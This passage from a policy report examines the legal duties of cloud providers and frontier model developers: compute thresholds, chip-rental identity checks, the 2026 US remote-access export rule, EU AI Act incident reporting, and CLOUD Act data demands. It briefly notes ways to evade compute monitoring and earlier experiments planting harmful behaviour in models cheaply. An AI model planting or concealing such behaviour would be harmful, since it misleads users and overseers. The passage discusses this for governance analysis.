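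Finally, the customer should keep its own copies of everything it would need to start again elsewhere, including its system prompts, tool definitions, test questions, uploaded files and any conversation history that it has a right to store. If it has fine-tuned a closed model, it usually can't take the adapter away, and the adapter would be useless without the main weights. It should therefore keep the fine-tuning examples, which it can use to train a different model. It should export these copies on a schedule, since a suspended customer may no longer be able to log in. Greenberg Traurig also recommends recording when access stopped and which model took over, so that the business can later identify which model gave a disputed answer.

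## Legal duties of cloud providers and model developers

When the US government wanted to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, it wrote to Anthropic, which was able to switch the model off. Much of the law on hosted models likewise puts duties on the few companies that own the chips or trained the model, because governments can't supervise millions of users. Banks and airlines have long had similar duties. Banks must know their customers and look out for laundered money, and airlines must check passengers' identities and turn some of them away.

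### Four roles for the owner of the chips

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out chips should secure their buildings and machines, keep records of who uses them, verify what customers claim about themselves and their work, and enforce the rules by refusing or ending service. The companies could keep most records to themselves and hand them over to the government only when a warrant or a specific law required it.

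How well a company can do this depends on what it can see. The table distinguishes between what a provider can learn from its own records and what it could learn only by reading customers' work.

| Role | Visible from the provider's own records | Hidden unless it reads the customer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Who entered the building or logged in to the control systems, and how much data left each machine | Whether that data was answers to users or a copy of the weights |
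| Keeping records | The customer's name, payment details, chip hours and dates | Which model the customer trained or ran, and for whom |
| Verifying | Identity papers, whether the chips are probably training or serving, and roughly how many operations they have done | The training data, the results of safety tests and the content of prompts |
| Enforcing | Whether the account is open and its chips are running | Whether a particular answer helped somebody commit a crime |

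Providers already collect most of the information in the middle column for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from serving. Training keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, exchanging a lot of data with each other and little with the outside. A chat service runs on many small groups of chips that rarely exchange data, and its load rises and falls with its users' working day. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a model in training generates large amounts of text, much as it would for customers.

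A customer can also hide a training run by splitting it between providers. If the customer rents 15,000 chips from each of two providers, each provider sees only half the computing. Heim and colleagues list evasion among the unsolved problems. They also say that a provider can't currently confirm which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Attestation might eventually let customers prove these facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

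The four roles fit a company that rents out hardware. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to a ready-made model from their definition of a compute provider. Amazon therefore counts as one when a developer trains on its chips, but not when it runs Claude on Bedrock. Yet Amazon can see much more of what customers do on Bedrock, because its machines process their prompts in readable form.

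### Why training thresholds miss serving

Lawmakers need some way to pick out the few customers who matter, and they have mostly chosen the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common threshold is 10²⁶. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips reach it in

10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million. A provider will notice a customer of that size, and a regulator can expect both the provider and the customer to complete some paperwork.

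Using a finished model takes far less computation. Generating one token takes about two operations per weight, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for a model with 70 billion weights. At 8,000 tokens a second, the eight-chip machine described earlier generates 28.8 million tokens in an hour. This takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, a 25-millionth of the threshold. The hour costs $16 and produces enough text for 96,000 personalised scam emails of 300 tokens each.

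A lower threshold wouldn't solve this. The same machine would need about 2,800 years of serving to reach 10²⁶ operations, but a popular homework helper running on 10,000 such machines would reach that total in three and a half months. A threshold for serving would single out the busiest services, but the danger depends on what users ask, which the chip owner's meter doesn't record.

Training compute thresholds are still useful for choosing which developers to regulate. California and the European Union both use them this way, then attach duties to the finished model.

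### Identity checks and the new US rule on rented chips

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is the proposed know-your-customer rule of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It responded to a simple problem. Foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to others, sometimes through foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are. The rule would have required American companies that rent out computing to do the following:

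1. Verify the identity of every foreign customer.
2. Make foreign resellers of their services do the same.
3. Report to Commerce when a foreign customer's order could let it train a large model with abilities useful in cyberattacks.
4. Restrict or close accounts if Commerce found that a person or country was a persistent source of such attacks.

Companies with a good security programme could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

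The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in a version based on a March 2025 copy. The training reports relied on President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rely on an order from Trump's first term, so Commerce could still revive them.

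Congress has considered two narrower measures. The Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would go further and let BIS require licences for using controlled chips remotely. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and the bill will lapse if that doesn't happen before the current Congress ends in early January.

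BIS went ahead without the new law. On 19 November 2026 it put into force a rule that it said should stop companies getting around chip controls "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). American rules already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many had rented them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries instead.

The new rule applies to data centres outside the United States that give companies from China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. It also covers access by companies from Macau and by subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in any of these places. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that BIS calculates from a chip's specifications. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 Nvidia H100 chips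 exceed it.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 2,000 H100s and rents 800 of them to a firm with a parent company in Shenzhen. The 800 chips come to 12.7 million units, so the centre needs a licence, even if it bought the chips legally and long ago. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the end of the 90-day period for obtaining a licence for arrangements that existed before the rule. Renting out only 700 chips would keep the centre under the limit, unless it shares work with another data centre that serves such companies.

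The rule applies according to the number of chips, whatever customers use them for, except in systems that only rank or recommend products and content. It therefore covers serving models as well as training them. With 758 H100s, a company would need ten and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but it could serve about 18,000 long conversations at once with a 70-billion-weight model. Criminal use that needs only eight chips for an hour falls far below the limit.

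Companies that sell chips to data centres now have to know who the data centres' customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a seller should obtain and keep records of the data centre's identity checks on those customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide these records, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The seller also has to warn the data centre that a later change of use may need a licence.

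Indirect customers make compliance harder. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. If a data centre rents chips to an inference provider that sells model outputs through a router, only the company running the router knows who the users are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask for this information.

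The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. It therefore does not prevent the firm from Shenzhen from renting its 800 chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks there, but it remains unfinished.

A court might strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that cloud services are not exports, and that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the power. BIS can answer that it is regulating the use of exported chips, which is closer to its traditional work. Its argument looks weaker for past exports, which it says already needed a licence if the chips were for a foreign data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese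 company. It asks companies that exported without one to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call such claims contestable, and a company that relied on the earlier advice would have a reasonable defence.

The same rule abolished the export classification for model weights that BIS had created in January 2025. The control list no longer has a standing entry for frontier model weights as such, but BIS can still write to a single developer, as it did over Fable 5.

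### State laws on frontier developers

Since January 2026, California has imposed duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration, including by their own staff, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. They must also publish a report with each new or substantially changed frontier model.

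Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft or unauthorised alteration of the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under that part of the definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of its whole model by a foreign intelligence service if nobody had been hurt.

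New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting period of 72 hours. California's law requires large developers to describe how far they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an outside audit, so a company could report that it hardly uses them. The law's main sanction, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, is small for companies of this size. The law may have more effect by making it risky to issue false public statements about safety and by protecting employees who report problems.

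### The EU AI Act

The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These duties also apply to American and Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU.

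A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Meta refused. It sets different deadlines for an initial report of a serious incident:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious security breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

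The duty to protect the physical infrastructure is awkward for a developer that doesn't control it. For Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic has to obtain that protection from Amazon by contract. As a cloud provider, Amazon also has its own duties under NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security. NIS2 requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Anthropic and Amazon could therefore each have to report the same theft to a different authority.

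A company that modifies somebody else's model can become its provider in the eyes of the law. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the point at one third of the computing used to train the original. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. Llama 3.1 70B learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

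A company that alters the model becomes a provider if the alteration takes more than 2.1 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸, or 1/500,000 of that threshold. Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on an open-weight one, might exceed the threshold if it did a great deal of its own training. An inference provider that compresses the weights or adds a hidden system prompt stays far below it.

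This test is easy to apply and spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But it measures the effort behind a change, and in the experiments described earlier, researchers planted harmful behaviour in models with very little effort. A host that did the same wouldn't owe the duties of a model provider, though other laws may still apply, including those on fraud and consumer protection.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, ask for access to source code, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

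Few of the failures described so far would have triggered any of these reports. Claude Code's loss of quality in spring 2026, for example, injured nobody and did not breach security. These laws focus on disasters, so customers who want to know about smaller changes still depend on contracts, their own tests and the company's willingness to tell them.

### Surveillance and the US Constitution

The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, a statement by the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), points out that a provider can't know who is foreign without checking everyone. For each foreign customer, the provider would have had to keep names, addresses, payment details and the time of every login, and show them to Commerce on demand. CDT also argues that a federal privacy law, the Stored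 Communications Act, forbids handing over some of these records without a subpoena or similar order.

Lu (2025) concludes in *Compute Monitoring* that the US government can probably require providers to report objective figures such as chip hours or the length of a training run. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but Americans lose much of its protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial.

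Lu treats encrypted files differently because a customer who encrypts them has taken steps to keep them private. A provider that searches such files only because the government tells it to may count as the government's agent, and the search then has to meet constitutional standards. Consent in the terms of service may help the government if the terms are specific enough. Lu also argues under the First Amendment that, if code is speech, a law that forces a provider to write a decryption tool forces it to speak.

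The 2024 proposal came close to this limit. It would have required providers to report models based on what the models might be able to do, with no explanation of how a provider that can't see a model could judge that. The proposal never took effect, so no court has ruled on it. The argument that a decryption tool is compelled speech is the less certain of the two, because governments already make companies write software for many purposes, such as tax reporting.

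Heim and colleagues can reply that most of their proposals need only the figures that Lu considers permissible. Their proposals also target a small number of companies with very large workloads, which have weaker privacy claims than individuals. This is a good answer for training, but it helps much less for serving, because the evidence of misuse is in the prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic can search prompts under their own terms and for their own reasons, but if a law made them search every conversation on behalf of the police, the constitutional objection would fully apply.

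### Relocation, cost and conflicts of interest

Companies commenting on the planned identity checks warned BIS that foreign customers might move to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues accept this and say that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it too. The November 2026 rule instead applies to American-controlled chips wherever they are. A customer therefore can't avoid it by moving from an American company's data centre in Singapore to a local one with the same chips, but could by switching to Chinese chips, if it can get enough of them and make them work. The rule could therefore slow Chinese developers now and help Chinese chip makers later.

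Some commenters also doubted that identity checks would catch anyone, since skilled hackers know how to avoid them. A hacker can use a front company or a stolen account. Checks still make attacks harder and give investigators a place to start, though they may not do more than that.

The cost of checking customers' identities depends heavily on the threshold above which checks are required. Commenters told BIS that most providers ask only for an email address and a payment method. If a proper check costs $2, a small inference provider spends 40 per cent of the $5 that a new customer might pay. For a customer who spends $139 million on a training run, even a $10,000 investigation adds less than 0.01 per cent. A high threshold spares small providers, but it also exempts customers who could do harm with only eight chips and a list of email addresses.

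The new rule burdens more operators than one might expect from the figure of 758 chips, because even a foreign data centre with no Chinese customers has to prove to its supplier that it has none. Large operators have lawyers to handle this, but a small operator's supplier may prefer to sell to someone else.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers and also sell models of their own, so under these rules they would be policing their rivals. A cloud company that checks a competitor's workload learns when a training run starts and how large it is. If it can also suspend service, it could cite a doubtful violation to delay a competing product. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because few customers are large enough to fall under the scheme, but they leave a full analysis to others. That reason isn't very reassuring, because those few customers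 are the ones that compete with the cloud companies.

The law could partly remedy this by making the cloud company send its records straight to the regulator, barring its model-building staff from seeing them, and leaving any decision to suspend a developer to the regulator, except in an emergency. Keeping the records adds little to the company's power, since it already knows its customers' chip hours from their bills. Companies that train models in their own data centres are harder to deal with. Heim and colleagues insist that internal use should count as well, but then Google's cloud staff would be checking Google's researchers, and only an outside inspector could tell whether they did it properly.

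### The CLOUD Act and locally run clouds

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. American courts may therefore be able to demand prompts that a European hospital stores in Frankfurt with such a provider. Congress passed the Act after Microsoft refused to hand over emails from a server in Ireland.

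Under the US CLOUD Act, American officials normally need a warrant from a judge to get the content of messages, and a provider can challenge the warrant. The Act doesn't let officials browse foreign servers. But the EU's data protection law doesn't recognise a foreign court's order by itself as a reason to transfer personal data, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that deal with some of these conflicts, but the EU doesn't have one yet.

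How often this happens is disputed. In 2025 Amazon said that since 2020 it had not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. That June, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee, under oath, that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. The risk is probably small for most customers, but a defence ministry or a company in a dispute with the US government has more reason to worry.

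American cloud companies have responded with European versions of their services. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, for example, has its own German company, data centres and staff. This reduces everyday access from the United States, but the American parent still owns the business, and a court might decide that the parent controls the data. A European-owned provider has no American parent. The table compares the main arrangements for a European customer.

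| Arrangement | American demand for stored prompts | American order to stop supplying a model |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud with a European data centre | Applies | The service stops |
| European company with an American parent | May apply through the parent | The service stops |
| European-owned cloud that resells an American developer's service | Applies to what the developer stores | The service stops |
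| European-owned cloud that runs open weights | Hard to enforce, unless the cloud also does business in the United States | The existing copy keeps working |
| Customer's own machine with open weights | Hard to enforce, unless the customer does business there | The existing copy keeps working |

The last column matters more than it used to. The Fable 5 order cut off customers in Europe without requiring any of their data, so storing prompts in Frankfurt would not have helped them. A European cloud running open-weight models would have kept operating, but it would still depend on American chips, and the US government can refuse licences for new ones.

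Governments can also demand data from European-owned providers. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let prosecutors in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, wherever it is stored, normally within ten days. Other countries claim similar powers. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give Canadian police data stored on servers outside Canada.

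Technical measures can limit what a provider is able to disclose, regardless of who owns the cloud. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over stored files only in encrypted form, though this doesn't protect live conversations. A provider that stores no data has no past records to produce, but a court can order it to start keeping them. A New York court did this in May 2025, when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The order, issued in a copyright case, lasted until September and did not cover API customers with zero data retention.
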